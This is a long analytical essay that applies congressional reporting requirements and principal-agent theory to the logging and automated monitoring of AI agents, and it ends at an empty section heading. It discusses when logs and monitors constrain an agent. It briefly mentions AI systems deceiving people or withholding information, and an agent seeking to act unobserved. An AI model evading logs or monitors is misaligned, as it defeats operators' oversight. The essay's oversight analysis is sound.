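# Statutory Reporting Requirements as a Model for Logging and Monitoring AI Agents

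## Delegation, discretion and the duty to report

A statutory reporting requirement is a legal provision that directs an executive body to send specified information to the legislature. The United States Congress used such requirements in its first sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). Congress now receives thousands of these reports each year, according to the Library of Congress' *A Primer on Congressionally Mandated Reports and How to Find Them*.

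Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf, such as buying goods or running code) delegate tasks they cannot fully watch, and want to know afterwards what happened. Legislatures have had the same problem for much longer, and have addressed it by requiring reports. For AI agents, engineers and lawmakers have turned to logs and monitoring software. How much we can learn about these tools from reporting requirements depends on how a duty to report affects the body that bears it.

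### Why principals delegate, and what they give up

A principal is a person or body that gives another a task or power and wants it used as intended. Congress acts as a principal when it gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate toxic chemicals. Legislators lack the time to study every chemical themselves, and few of them are toxicologists. Principals ordinarily delegate to gain from specialisation and division of labour, and Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that a principal who monitors everything directly loses those gains. Some principals also have less creditable motives. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, model a politician who also weighs the electoral effects of delegating, and find that under some conditions handing a decision to an expert bureaucrat gives the politician some plausible deniability.

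A delegate's expertise also makes it hard to oversee. An agency that has spent years studying a chemical knows things about it that no committee knows. It also knows which options it rejected and how carefully it considered them. Lupia and McCubbins call this hidden knowledge, and economists call the general condition information asymmetry. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, applies theories of human agents to artificial ones. It notes that the asymmetry exists before delegation, when the principal cannot tell how capable a candidate is, and persists afterward, when the principal cannot tell how well the delegate did the work. The sociologist Max Weber thought the expert's advantage was so large that a legislature that delegates in effect abdicates. Lupia and McCubbins conclude more narrowly that a legislature that can still reward and punish an agency abdicates only when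 it cannot tell which the agency's action deserves.

Discretion is the range of choices a delegate may make without further permission. The delegate may use it to pursue its own agenda. *Where does implementation lie?*, a study of delegation in the European Union, adds that the delegate may simply do a worse job than the principal would have done. In the economic model of *Delegation and discretion*, tight limits on discretion stop an untrustworthy delegate from choosing policies the principal dislikes, but they also stop a trustworthy one from doing some things the principal would have welcomed. The principal in the model therefore offers less discretion as the risk of untrustworthiness rises.

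A principal can remove some of a delegate's options, for instance by capping what it may spend. It can also leave the options open and impose a procedural constraint, a rule about how the delegate uses its power, such as a duty to consult, report or obtain approval. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, before the EPA can write a rule to regulate a substance, it must propose requirements for testing whether the substance is harmful. The agency still chooses which substances to pursue, but each choice requires more time and staff. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (2005), in *The Political Economy of Law*, treat such procedures as tools that elected officials design to shape what agencies decide. Political scientists who score statutes distinguish fourteen categories of constraint, including reporting requirements. Reporting requirements are unusual among these because, on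 their face, they leave the delegate's options unchanged.

Reporting requirements are appealing because legislators have few other ways to learn what an agency has done. According to Lupia and McCubbins, a legislator can monitor the agency directly, hear from the agency itself, or hear from an informed third party. Direct monitoring, often called police-patrol oversight, takes a lot of time. Third parties, whose complaints fire-alarm oversight relies on, have their own interests and may misrepresent what the agency did. The agency very likely has the information but may be reluctant to share it. A reporting requirement removes the agency's legal right to stay silent, but does not by itself make the agency candid.

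### What Congress requires agencies to report

The legal force of a reporting requirement depends on where Congress puts it. Marchsteiner (2021), in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress*, explains that a requirement in a statute binds the agency, while the same words in a committee's report do not, although an agency may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) identifies 3,359 requirements in the laws of a single two-year Congress, the 115th, and does not present that figure as complete. Most provisions specify who must report, to whom, on what and by when. The report sorts the requirements roughly into those for notices, descriptive accounts, plans and studies.

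Under the Agriculture Improvement Act of 2018, the Secretary of Agriculture must notify the agriculture committees of both chambers at least 30 days before closing any field office of the Natural Resources Conservation Service, which helps farmers protect soil and water. Members can use the month to consult the department, or to try to change or block the decision. Lawyers and political scientists would call this a report-and-wait provision, because the action can't take effect until it has been reported and a set period has passed. Other notices come too late for members to intervene beforehand. Under a public-health statute that Marchsteiner quotes, for example, the Secretary of Health and Human Services has to explain a certain kind of declaration to Congress within 30 days *after* making it.

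An account covers what an agency has already done. In the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, a law on the opioid crisis, Congress required the Attorney General to report every year for about five years on how many reports of suspicious drug orders there were, what actions followed, and what information went to the states. The statute requires the actions to be reported "in the aggregate", so a committee can learn from such a report how busy the department was but can't reconstruct individual cases.

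A statute can require an agency to report what it plans to do. The Harry W. Colmery Veterans Educational Assistance Act of 2017 gave the Secretary of Veterans Affairs 180 days to submit a plan for changing the computer system that handles education claims, so that rules in the software would decide claims with "little human intervention". According to the Congressional Research Service, a required plan can force an agency to attend to something it would rather put off, and legislators can later measure the agency's progress against any timetable in the plan.

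Congress asks for a study when it wants to understand a problem or judge a programme. In 2018 it directed the Secretary of Transportation to set up an advisory panel on the Federal Aviation Administration's personnel and performance management systems. The panel had to develop recommendations and report its findings to the Secretary, the head of the agency and the responsible committees of Congress. Such a study may improve the next law, but it need not reveal much about how officials recently used a particular power. A descriptive account of what officials did is therefore closer to the records that AI agents leave behind.

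Some provisions withhold money until an agency submits a report. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018, Congress allowed the Army to spend no more than half of its money for upgrading M113 armoured vehicles until the Secretary of the Army submitted a strategy for the upgrade. That plainly restricts the Army, at least until the strategy arrives. A yearly tally with no condition attached is harder to classify as a restriction. The Congressional Research Service mentions that a reporting requirement can serve as a compromise between members who want to grant the executive a power and members who do not. The members who oppose the grant presumably think the report is worth something, though less than refusing the power.

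### AI agents and the records they leave

An AI agent, as Kolt describes it, takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, with only limited human involvement. A chatbot, by contrast, produces text. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and can change its permissions or stop it.

Suppose a firm has an AI agent buy its office supplies. The office manager tells it to keep the stockroom full, use approved suppliers and spend at most $500 a week. These instructions leave open whether it should buy in bulk and whether a cheap toner that voids the printer's warranty counts as a saving. Kolt argues that instructions to AI agents will inevitably have gaps like these, so the agent must exercise discretion much as a human buyer would.

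The firm can keep an action log, a time-ordered record of what the agent did, which tool it used and what the result was. The log might show that at 9:14 a.m. the agent queried the stock database and found two boxes of paper, at 9:15 it searched a supplier's catalogue, and at 9:17 it ordered thirty boxes at $180 and received the supplier's confirmation number.

An accountant who reads that log still cannot tell who allowed the purchase. The firm needs an audit trail, a set of records linked and protected well enough for an outsider to reconstruct who did what and on whose authority. It would link the 9:17 order to the agent's identity, the manager's instruction, the spending limit in force that day and the invoice. It would also have to prevent anyone, including the agent, from altering those records later.

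An automated monitor is software that checks an agent's actions, directly or through its logs, and flags or stops any that look wrong. If the agent tries to order $900 worth of toner, the monitor might hold the order before it reaches the supplier. A cheaper monitor might read the log overnight and warn the manager only after the toner has shipped.

Writers on AI safety do not all draw these lines in the same place. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) separates real-time monitoring from "activity logs" and adds identifiers that show which AI agent is involved in an interaction. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, includes restrictions on an agent's tools and permissions in real-time monitoring. This blurs an important distinction between restricting an agent and monitoring it. If the firm removes the agent's access to the payment page, the agent cannot pay, whether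 or not anyone is watching.

### Where the two settings match

The roles in the two settings line up fairly well.

| Role | Congress | AI agents | The supplies example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Legislature | Operator | The firm |
| Delegate | Executive agency | AI agent | The purchasing agent |
| Grant of power | Statute | Instructions and permissions | Approved suppliers, $500 a week |
| Record | Report | Action log or audit trail | Entries for each search and order |
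| Reader | Committee | Reviewer | The office manager, or a monitor |

A reviewer is the person, body or program that reads a report or log and judges it against a standard. Congressional committees have a formal duty to review under the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which directs them to study all pertinent reports that agencies submit (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, 2026). An operator's reviewer has such a duty only if someone imposes it.

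Private law has long paired delegation with a duty to inform. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law, under which an agent must make reasonable efforts to give material facts to the principal and must also keep and render accounts. Kolt finds the duty of disclosure hard to apply to AI agents because researchers cannot yet establish what an AI agent "knows". A duty to record actions avoids that difficulty, since a log can show that the order for thirty boxes went out at 9:17 without establishing what the agent knew.

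The analogy is weaker when it comes to who writes the record. An agency writes its own report and chooses the emphasis and some of the figures. With an AI agent, the surrounding software can write the log. The program that sends orders to the supplier's website, for example, can record each one without the agent having any part in the wording. This gives the operator an advantage over a congressional committee receiving a department's report. But the log covers only actions that pass through that program, and it doesn't include the agent's reasons. If the manager asks the agent why it picked the cheap toner, the answer is again the delegate's own account, and Kolt points to research in which AI systems deceived people or strategically withheld information.

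Sanctions are the other weak point. An agency that displeases Congress can lose money or powers, and its officials know this when they act. The Congressional Research Service therefore suggests that a duty to notify may discourage the executive from steps that would provoke a legislative response. An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever their makers program them to maximise and do not necessarily care about money. Kolt also finds limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest, and argues that the problem is often a lack of competence. Logging would not stop an agent from misreading the warranty terms.

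If so, the log has an effect only when someone reads it and acts on it, as when the manager sees the toner and tightens the agent's permissions. An official, by contrast, can worry about a report that nobody has opened yet, because somebody might.

An agent's speed makes its reports harder to review. A thirty-day wait is sensible before closing a field office, but the purchasing agent acts in seconds, and Kolt doubts that human oversight alone can cope with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. An operator can still borrow the report-and-wait provision by having the software hold every order above $200 until the manager approves it, though each hold uses up some of the time the firm hoped to save by using an agent.

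Suppose the firm only has its software record every purchase. The agent can still buy anything it could buy before. The Attorney General, who must submit a yearly tally of drug orders, is in a similar position but may have to answer for the numbers. Does a duty to record narrow the delegate's choices, or only preserve evidence of them?

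## Theory: police patrols, fire alarms and when a report changes conduct

A duty to record does not limit what a delegate can do, but the delegate may still avoid some actions if it expects someone to read the record and act on it. Political scientists developed this argument about Congress in the 1980s and 1990s, drawing on economists' work on what a principal gains from monitoring.

### Patrols and alarms

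McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's actions on its own initiative. Committees read documents, commission studies and hold hearings to find violations and discourage others. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself, so committees can wait for complaints. Many scholars in the early 1980s thought Congress had lost control of the executive because its committees seldom investigated agencies or checked their work systematically. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that these scholars had looked only for police-patrol oversight.

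McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress would prefer alarms. They assumed that members want credit from potential supporters. Members on patrol spend much of their time examining decisions that harmed none of these people, which earns them little credit. Since they can examine only a sample, they may also miss decisions that did harm supporters. A complaint directs them to a harm that somebody already feels, and they can take credit for fixing it. Alarms also leave most of the work to others. A patrol takes up Congress's own time and staff, whereas under an alarm system outside groups follow the agency's work, and agencies and courts hear the complaints.

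Congress can make fire alarms easier to sound. Ordinarily a citizen who challenges a regulation in court must show damage to his own interests. Lupia and McCubbins point out that environmental statutes such as the Endangered Species Act let citizens sue over the interests of threatened wildlife, and that some agencies have set up offices to help consumers pay for legal challenges. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to announce a planned rule and take comments, so affected groups hear of it while they can still object. A reporting requirement can serve either police-patrol or fire-alarm oversight, because a committee may go through the report itself or an interest group may read a published copy and complain.

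Fire alarms still place some burden on Congress. Hall and Miler (2008) note that individual legislators must sometimes decide to intervene for these procedures to work at all. Gailmard (2009) observes in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* that an interest group may also expect a favour for its information.

### Missing victims and interested complainants

An alarm depends on a victim who knows about the harm and has the resources to complain. Suppose an agency lets a factory release slightly more of a pollutant than the statute allows, and a million people each bear a small extra risk of illness. Probably none of them will notice. If the agency had been too strict, the factory would have noticed at once and called its lawyers. McCubbins and Schwartz answered that even disadvantaged groups often have public spokesmen. Spokesmen help when a group knows it has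 a grievance, but they can't complain about a release that nobody has measured. A patrol could find the release if the factory were in its sample.

Complainants also have their own interests. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) describe an economic model by Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it denies them a benefit and keep quiet when it grants one they don't deserve. Students do the same with grades. A committee that relies on such complaints will hear about officials who are too strict but almost never about those who are too generous. Cameron and Gordon also discuss a model of appeals courts in which a dissenting judge alerts the Supreme Court that the majority has strayed from the Supreme Court's doctrine. A dissenter with extreme views may raise the alarm so often that the Supreme Court stops listening.

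Congress may not act even when an alarm is accurate. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that legislators care about oversight only when it affects their election, so they will respond to alarms about politically prominent agencies and leave other agencies alone. Benjamin Olken later tested how patrols and alarms compare in practice by comparing audits with community monitoring of village road projects in Indonesia.

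### What silence shows

If a committee holds no hearings on an agency for five years and nobody complains, officials may be so wary of an alarm that they do what the committee wants. The committee may also have lost interest, leaving officials to do as they please. Weingast and Moran (1983) raised this problem in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* Perfect control and no control would both produce few hearings and few punishments, so an observer can't tell which is present by counting hearings or punishments.

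Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on Lupia and McCubbins, adopts McCubbins and Schwartz's point that a lack of visible monitoring does not show that control has been lost. That is right, but it does not show that control exists either. Moe complained that theories of congressional control showed how control might work and then assumed that it does.

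Weingast and Moran tried to settle the question by reasoning that if a committee controls an agency, the agency's conduct should change when the committee's preferences change. Their case was the Federal Trade Commission, which many people in the late 1970s regarded as a runaway agency that Congress had finally reined in. Weingast and Moran argued that the commission's activism had suited the legislators who oversaw it at the time, and that Congress turned against the commission after new members with different views replaced them.

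Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, reports that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a study by the political scientist Elaine Kamarck, who sees Congress becoming less willing to patrol. Neither finding settles whether Congress controls the executive, since a busy committee may have no influence.

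In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) ask when oversight is worth a committee's effort. They expected committees to have most influence when Congress and the president share goals, since an agency facing a divided government can side with the president. Using hearings from 1946 to 2010, they found that committees were as active in the first session after one party regained control of both branches as they were under divided government. In later data, committees in these sessions concentrated on agencies that shared their ideology. This is consistent with trying to change policy rather than merely embarrass an opponent, though MacDonald and McGrath concede that they can't show definitively that policy changed.

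An operator faces the same difficulty when an automated monitor never flags anything. The agent may be behaving well, or the monitor may be unable to recognise a violation. The operator can test the monitor by planting a known violation, an option Congress mostly lacks.

### Learning from a source that may mislead

When an alarm sounds or a report arrives, the principal has to decide how much of it to believe. Lupia and McCubbins model this decision, representing policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. An agency has proposed to replace an existing policy, and a legislator must accept or reject the proposal without knowing where on the line it lies. An informed source, which may be an interest group or the agency itself, says the proposal is better or worse for her than the existing policy, but it may be lying. With probability *v*, a third party (the "verifier") then reveals the truth,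 and a source that has lied incurs a penalty *t*. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate for herself before she decides.

Suppose the line measures the strictness of a pollution rule. The legislator would like 0.3 and the existing rule is at 0.6, so any proposal between 0 and 0.6 would bring policy closer to what she wants. The source tells her that the proposal is better than the existing rule. If the penalty for lying is 0.4 and the chance of verification is 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In this model nobody can gain more from a change of policy than the distance between the old policy and the new one. A source would therefore never lie about a proposal between 0.6 and 0.8, because the gain could not exceed the expected penalty, and the legislator can rule out that range. She still can't rule out a proposal at 0.9, where the gain from lying could exceed the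 expected penalty, so she can't be sure that the source is honest.

The penalty is one of four conditions under which she can learn from a source. Another is that the source has to use scarce resources to act. If an agency with few staff assigns many of them to a proposal, she can infer that the proposal departs considerably from existing policy, though not whether she will like it. She can also learn from a source that probably shares her goals, since it has little reason to mislead her. Finally, verification helps even without the penalty, because a lie is less likely to get the source what it wants if the truth may come out. According to Lupia and McCubbins, hardly any of these conditions is strictly necessary or sufficient by itself. But if none of them holds, the legislator learns nothing from the source, and if she also lacks the resources to investigate for herself, delegating amounts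 to abdicating.

Bawn doubts that legislators can often count on sharing goals with the groups that complain to them. The groups that follow a regulator are usually the ones that benefit from its rules and the ones that pay for them, and both tend to want more extreme policies than either Congress or the agency does. Legislators have a good idea of what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association want from air-quality standards, even when they don't know exactly what current policy achieves. If Bawn is right, the credibility of a complaint from either group has to come mostly from penalties and verification. Rival groups can supply some of both, since each would like to expose the other's exaggerations. Congress also created its own auditor in 1921, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which examines agencies' books and investigates particular programmes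 at members' request.

Cameron and Gordon reach a similar conclusion about elections. A challenger has a strong incentive to search an incumbent's record for misconduct, and the accusations can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls them fake and many voters disregard them.

An agency's report to Congress is a message of this kind, from a source that knows a lot and may have different goals. How much a committee can learn from it depends largely on whether an auditor or a rival could contradict it, and on what the agency would lose if they did. When the surrounding software writes an AI agent's action log, the log is not a message from the agent, so the four conditions matter only when the agent explains its own actions.

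### The deterrence condition

Lupia and McCubbins note that a penalty for lying need be neither large nor certain. It is enough that the chance of catching a liar, the chance of punishing a liar once caught, and the size of the penalty give a positive product when multiplied together. The same reasoning extends to a delegate who is tempted to exceed its mandate. The delegate will do so when

gain > P(recorded) × P(read) × P(recognised) × sanction.

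P(recorded) is the chance that the record captures the act. P(read) is the chance that someone reads the record once it exists, and P(recognised) is the chance that this reader sees the violation in it. The condition assumes a delegate who roughly knows these chances and cares only about the expected cost.

Suppose a firm's software records 95% of a human buyer's purchases, and the manager reads 2% of the records and recognises half of the violations in them. The chance that a given violation leads to a sanction is then 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0095, slightly less than one in a hundred. If losing the job would cost the buyer $50,000, the expected sanction is $475, and any fraud worth more than that is worth attempting. If the manager read every record, the chance would be 0.95 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the expected sanction $23,750. If the firm instead bought software that recorded every purchase,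 but the manager still read only 2% of the records, the expected sanction would rise only from $475 to $500.

In practice the terms affect one another. A manager who reads fifty times as many records will probably recognise a smaller share of the violations in them. Software can do the reading instead, though the cost varies. How the manager picks his 2% also matters. If he reads every order above some amount and none below it, a buyer who knows the rule faces a chance of 0.475 on large orders and zero on small ones, and the average describes neither well.

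A reviewer is more likely to catch a violation that is repeated. If a buyer commits the same kind of violation a hundred times, and each has a 0.0095 chance of being caught, the manager has about a 61% chance of catching at least one. But this calculation assumes that each reading is independent. A manager who doesn't know that cheap toner voids the printer's warranty will miss the violation every time.

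Misconduct is hard to recognize when the delegate is an expert. The philosopher Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that transparency requires outsiders to evaluate an expert's reasons and actions, which they often lack the understanding to do well. Readers can also mistake legitimate conduct for misconduct. Suppose the manager reads every record and wrongly condemns 5% of the legitimate purchases he sees. An honest buyer then faces a chance of 0.95 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.0475 of a sanction on each purchase, five times the chance a dishonest buyer faced when the manager read only 2% of records. The honest buyer may start avoiding unusual purchases that the firm would have welcomed. Prendergast finds a similar problem in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, using the Los Angeles police as his example. Officials monitored by outsiders can become excessively worried about being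 investigated.

The sanction can be political or reputational rather than a fine or a dismissal. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings affect agencies because they carry an implicit threat of legislation. Gailmard cites research in which senior officials made avoiding embarrassment a priority, partly because a public scolding makes it harder for them to manage their staff.

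Adding readers may not raise the chance that someone reads a report, and Gailmard shows why. In his model, two committees can each spend resources to audit an agency, and whatever one learns the other learns too. A second audit raises the chance of discovering the truth from 0.5 to 0.75 if each audit succeeds with probability 0.5, but only from 0.9 to 0.99 if each succeeds with probability 0.9. Better audits can therefore make each committee more tempted to leave the work to the other, even when both want the same thing from the agency. Gailmard finds that improved auditing can sometimes leave the committees jointly worse off. Similarly, when several offices receive a record, each may leave the careful reading to the others, so that nobody does it.

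### Whether more information always helps

The deterrence condition suggests that a principal should want as much information as it can practically obtain. The economist Bengt Holmström gave this idea a formal basis in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). The paper considers a principal who sees the outcome of a task but not how hard the delegate worked. The outcome depends on both effort and luck.

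His example is a machine repairer whose effort determines how long, on average, the machine runs before it breaks down again. If the owner could see the effort, he would pay a flat fee of 1/4 for an effort of 1, in the model's units. Since he can't, he has to tie pay to running time. The best available contract pays 1/16 if the machine fails at once and more the longer it runs, and the repairer responds with an effort of only 1/2. Their combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Much of the difficulty is that the repairer dislikes risk, and this contract lowers his pay when the machine breaks down early through bad luck.

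Holmström's rule for the best contract shows how a further signal would help. If *x* is the outcome, *a* the effort and *s(x)* the repairer's pay, then

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

G′ and U′ are the value of an extra dollar to the owner and to the repairer. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ is positive when the owner wants more effort than he is getting. The function f gives the likelihood of each outcome at a given effort, and fₐ is how fast that likelihood changes as effort rises. The ratio fₐ/f is positive for outcomes that more effort makes more likely, so the rule gives the repairer a bonus for those outcomes and a penalty for the others.

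If the owner also has a rough timesheet, an early breakdown looks like bad luck when the repairer worked long hours and like neglect when the repairer worked ten minutes. The owner can treat the two cases differently, which exposes the repairer to less luck while keeping the same incentive to work. Holmström proved that any information about the delegate's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if it adds to what is already known. A second clock that measured only running time would not help, because the owner already has that information.

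The result depends on conditions that often fail outside the model. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a delegate who is indifferent to risk, since the principal can let such a delegate bear the outcome. The principal must also be able to write a contract that uses the signal, but Congress can't pay an agency by formula. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his shift from narrow models of pay for performance towards employees with several tasks and firms that use many instruments besides pay. When an employee has several tasks, rewarding the one that a timesheet captures may draw effort away from the rest.

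Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, examines what happens when there is no such contract and the delegate mainly wants to look competent. He distinguishes between observing the consequences of an action and observing the action itself. In his worked example, adapted here to an office, a buyer must decide each year whether to stock up on paper before a possible price rise. The chance of a rise is 50%. Half of all buyers are good, and neither the buyer nor the manager knows whether this one is. A good buyer always senses a coming rise, but when no rise is coming, his hunch is right only half the time. A bad buyer's hunch is right half the time in either case.

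If the manager learns only whether the decision turned out right, the buyer does best by following his hunch, and he is right 5/8 of the time. The manager also learns something about the buyer, since the chance that the buyer is good is 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure.

Now suppose the manager can also see whether the buyer stocked up. If buyers still followed their hunches, the manager would know that one who failed to stock up before a rise was bad, because a good buyer would have sensed the rise. A buyer who stocked up needlessly would look no worse than average. So every buyer has a reason to stock up, whatever his hunch. If they all do, the decision is right only half the time and the manager can no longer tell good buyers from bad ones, so seeing the action leaves him worse off in both respects.

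This doesn't always happen. Prat shows that observing the action does harm when one hunch is a much better sign of ability than the other. If a good buyer could also recognise at least three out of four years without a rise, buyers would keep following their hunches, and the manager would benefit from seeing what they did. Prat also finds that the more reliably a principal observes consequences, the more safely it can observe actions, because the fear of visible failure discourages conformity. He notes that the open-government laws of more than thirty countries allow some secrecy while a decision is still being made. He also cites a study of American investment funds in which pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. The difference is consistent with his model but could have many other causes.

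An action log shows almost immediately what a delegate did, but the consequences may take months to appear. Prat's model gives most cause for concern in that situation, at least if the delegate cares how its record looks. An AI agent has no career to think about, as the buyer does, but an operator who chose or retrained agents according to how their logs looked could create a similar pressure. The remedy in Prat's model is also hard to apply to a log. The manager must promise in advance not to look, but once the decision is made he always gains by looking, and a stored log can be opened at any time.

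### Three routes from a record to a constraint

The argument so far has mostly concerned a delegate that holds back because it anticipates review. Such a delegate must respond to possible consequences, but these need not be punishments. Lupia and McCubbins observe that officials prefer not to spend effort on actions that the legislature will reverse, so a legislature that gets better at spotting harmful proposals should receive fewer of them. An AI agent pursuing a goal might likewise avoid steps that it expects someone to undo. It might also look for ways to take those steps unobserved. An agent that takes no account of review will do neither, and the deterrence condition doesn't apply to it.

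A record can also constrain through correction, when someone reads it and then reverses the action or narrows the delegate's powers. The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig led to such a correction. According to MacDonald and McGrath, congressional oversight revealed that the Minerals Management Service, the agency responsible for offshore drilling, had failed to balance raising revenue against safety and environmental protection. The Secretary of the Interior reorganised the agency by order, and his department issued new rules on drilling safety. This correction did not depend on whether the agency's officials had feared an investigation beforehand, but it came after the spill and could limit only what the agency did next.

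Correcting a delegate requires authority over it, and committees don't always have enough. Under President Reagan, an appointee at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sharply reduced enforcement of employment law by telling his staff to do less. Congressional Democrats could see the decline, but the appointee answered to a president who was content with it. MacDonald and McGrath argue that committees had a much better chance of reversing such policies after 1993, when a Democratic president's appointees took over the agencies. An operator is usually in a stronger position, since it can change an AI agent's permissions without the agent's consent.

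The remaining route is to make the record a precondition for the action. An agency that skips the notice and comment required by the Administrative Procedure Act risks having a court strike down its rule. In an office, the payment program could reject any order that lacks a log entry naming the approved supplier and the remaining budget. This works even if sanctions don't influence the agent, because the program rejects the order either way.

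How much a precondition limits the delegate depends on how hard the entry is to produce. Lupia and McCubbins treat procedural steps as a burden that makes action less likely, and a heavy enough burden is equivalent to not delegating at all. Writing something down takes staff time, so even that requirement discourages officials a little. An AI agent can compose a plausible justification in seconds. If the payment program accepts any text, the requirement guarantees a record but prevents very little. To prevent a purchase, the program would have to check the entry against the spending limit or hold the order until a person approved it. A report-and-wait provision combines the precondition with correction, because the delay gives someone a chance to object before the action takes effect.

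### Conditions for a log to constrain

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Cameron and Gordon similarly require that the principal can make the delegate answer for an action under a system of rewards and sanctions. Under either definition, publishing information does not by itself make anyone accountable.

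Bovens's stages of information, questioning and consequences, together with the deterrence condition, suggest that a log constrains a delegate when:

1. The log captures the action, and the delegate can't omit or alter the entry.
2. A reviewer reads the entry while there is still time to do something useful about it.
3. The reviewer can recognise a violation, and can obtain an explanation or further records when the entry leaves doubt.
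4. The reviewer, or someone who listens to the reviewer, can stop or reverse the action, narrow the delegate's powers or impose a sanction.
5. Where the log is supposed to deter, the delegate expects all this and would rather avoid it.

Correction needs only the first four. A precondition also needs them, but the program that controls the action can be the reviewer, and it must read the report before the action takes place.

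The Attorney General's yearly totals of suspicious drug orders do not meet the third condition. A detailed purchasing log does not meet the second if the manager never opens it.

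## How studies of statutes count reporting requirements as constraints

According to the theory described so far, a report or log constrains a delegate only if someone can read it and act on it. Political scientists who score how much discretion statutes give agencies usually count a reporting requirement as a constraint whether or not anybody reads the reports.

### The discretion index

The best-known scoring method comes from Epstein and O'Halloran's *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999). They needed a way to compare laws to answer critics who thought Congress was handing its lawmaking power to the executive with few constraints.

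They coded 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992, most of them from the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important legislation. They worked from the summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a periodical that follows Congress, rather than from the statutes themselves. The summaries listed an average of 45 major provisions per law.

Coders first had to decide which provisions delegated power. Epstein and O'Halloran's *Coding Rules for Discretion* (1999), an appendix to their book on the subject, defines delegation as any major provision that gives another governmental body authority to move policy away from the status quo. The right to issue subpoenas qualifies, and so does a grant programme in which the agency picks the recipients. The delegation ratio is

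r = provisions that delegate to the executive / all major provisions.

The coders then answered fourteen yes-or-no questions about each law, one for each kind of procedural constraint. If *k* is the number of kinds present, the discretion index is

d = r × (1 − k/14).

Epstein and O'Halloran calculate this by subtracting a constraint term, r × k/14, from r. Multiplying k/14 by r keeps a law with many constraints and little delegation from scoring below zero. A law scores 1 if every provision delegates and it contains none of the fourteen constraints, as with the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969. It scores 0 if it delegates nothing, as with the act that made Martin Luther King Jr.'s birthday a public holiday. A law with all fourteen constraints would also score 0, but none in the sample had more than twelve.

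The average law delegated authority in 28% of its provisions, contained between four and five of the fourteen constraints, and scored 0.18. Only nine laws scored above 0.5. Epstein and O'Halloran concluded that Congress does delegate, but moderately and with restrictions.

| Kind of constraint | What the coder looked for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | Procedures beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act | 79% |
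| Reporting requirements | Specific reporting duties on agency rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | A date on which delegated authority expires | 50% |
| Spending limits | A maximum the agency may allocate to an activity | 50% |
| Exemptions | A group, product or interest exempt from regulation for a period | 46% |
| Appointment power limits | Limits on appointments beyond the Senate's usual consent | 32% |
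| Consultation requirements | A duty to consult someone before a final action | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | A way for people the agency has harmed to appeal | 26% |
| Compensations | Extra time or another concession for a group, industry or state | 16% |
| Legislative veto | A power for Congress to cancel a regulation afterwards | 13% |
| Legislative action required | A need for Congress to approve the agency's decision | 12% |
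| Public hearings | An explicit duty to hold them | 12% |
| Executive action required | A need for the President or another agency to approve | 11% |
| Direct oversight | Review by someone outside the agency, such as an audit | 7% |

Reporting requirements were the second most common constraint Congress wrote into the laws, and direct oversight was the rarest. At least 48% of the laws required reports without providing for an outside review, a figure that assumes every law with direct oversight also had a reporting requirement. Somebody may have reviewed those agencies anyway.

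The 55% figure probably understates how many laws required reports of some kind. The coders' question was "Are any specific reporting requirements imposed on agency rulemaking?" Rulemaking means writing general regulations, so the question, read literally, excludes reports about individual cases, such as the Attorney General's yearly tally of suspicious drug orders. A magazine's summary of a long law may also omit a minor report.

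Two researchers coded each data set independently, a third checked their work, and Epstein and O'Halloran then went over every law themselves. We can therefore be fairly confident that a coder who answered "yes" had found a reporting requirement in the summary. It is much less clear that each requirement reduces an agency's freedom by the same amount.

### Scoring an AI agent's mandate

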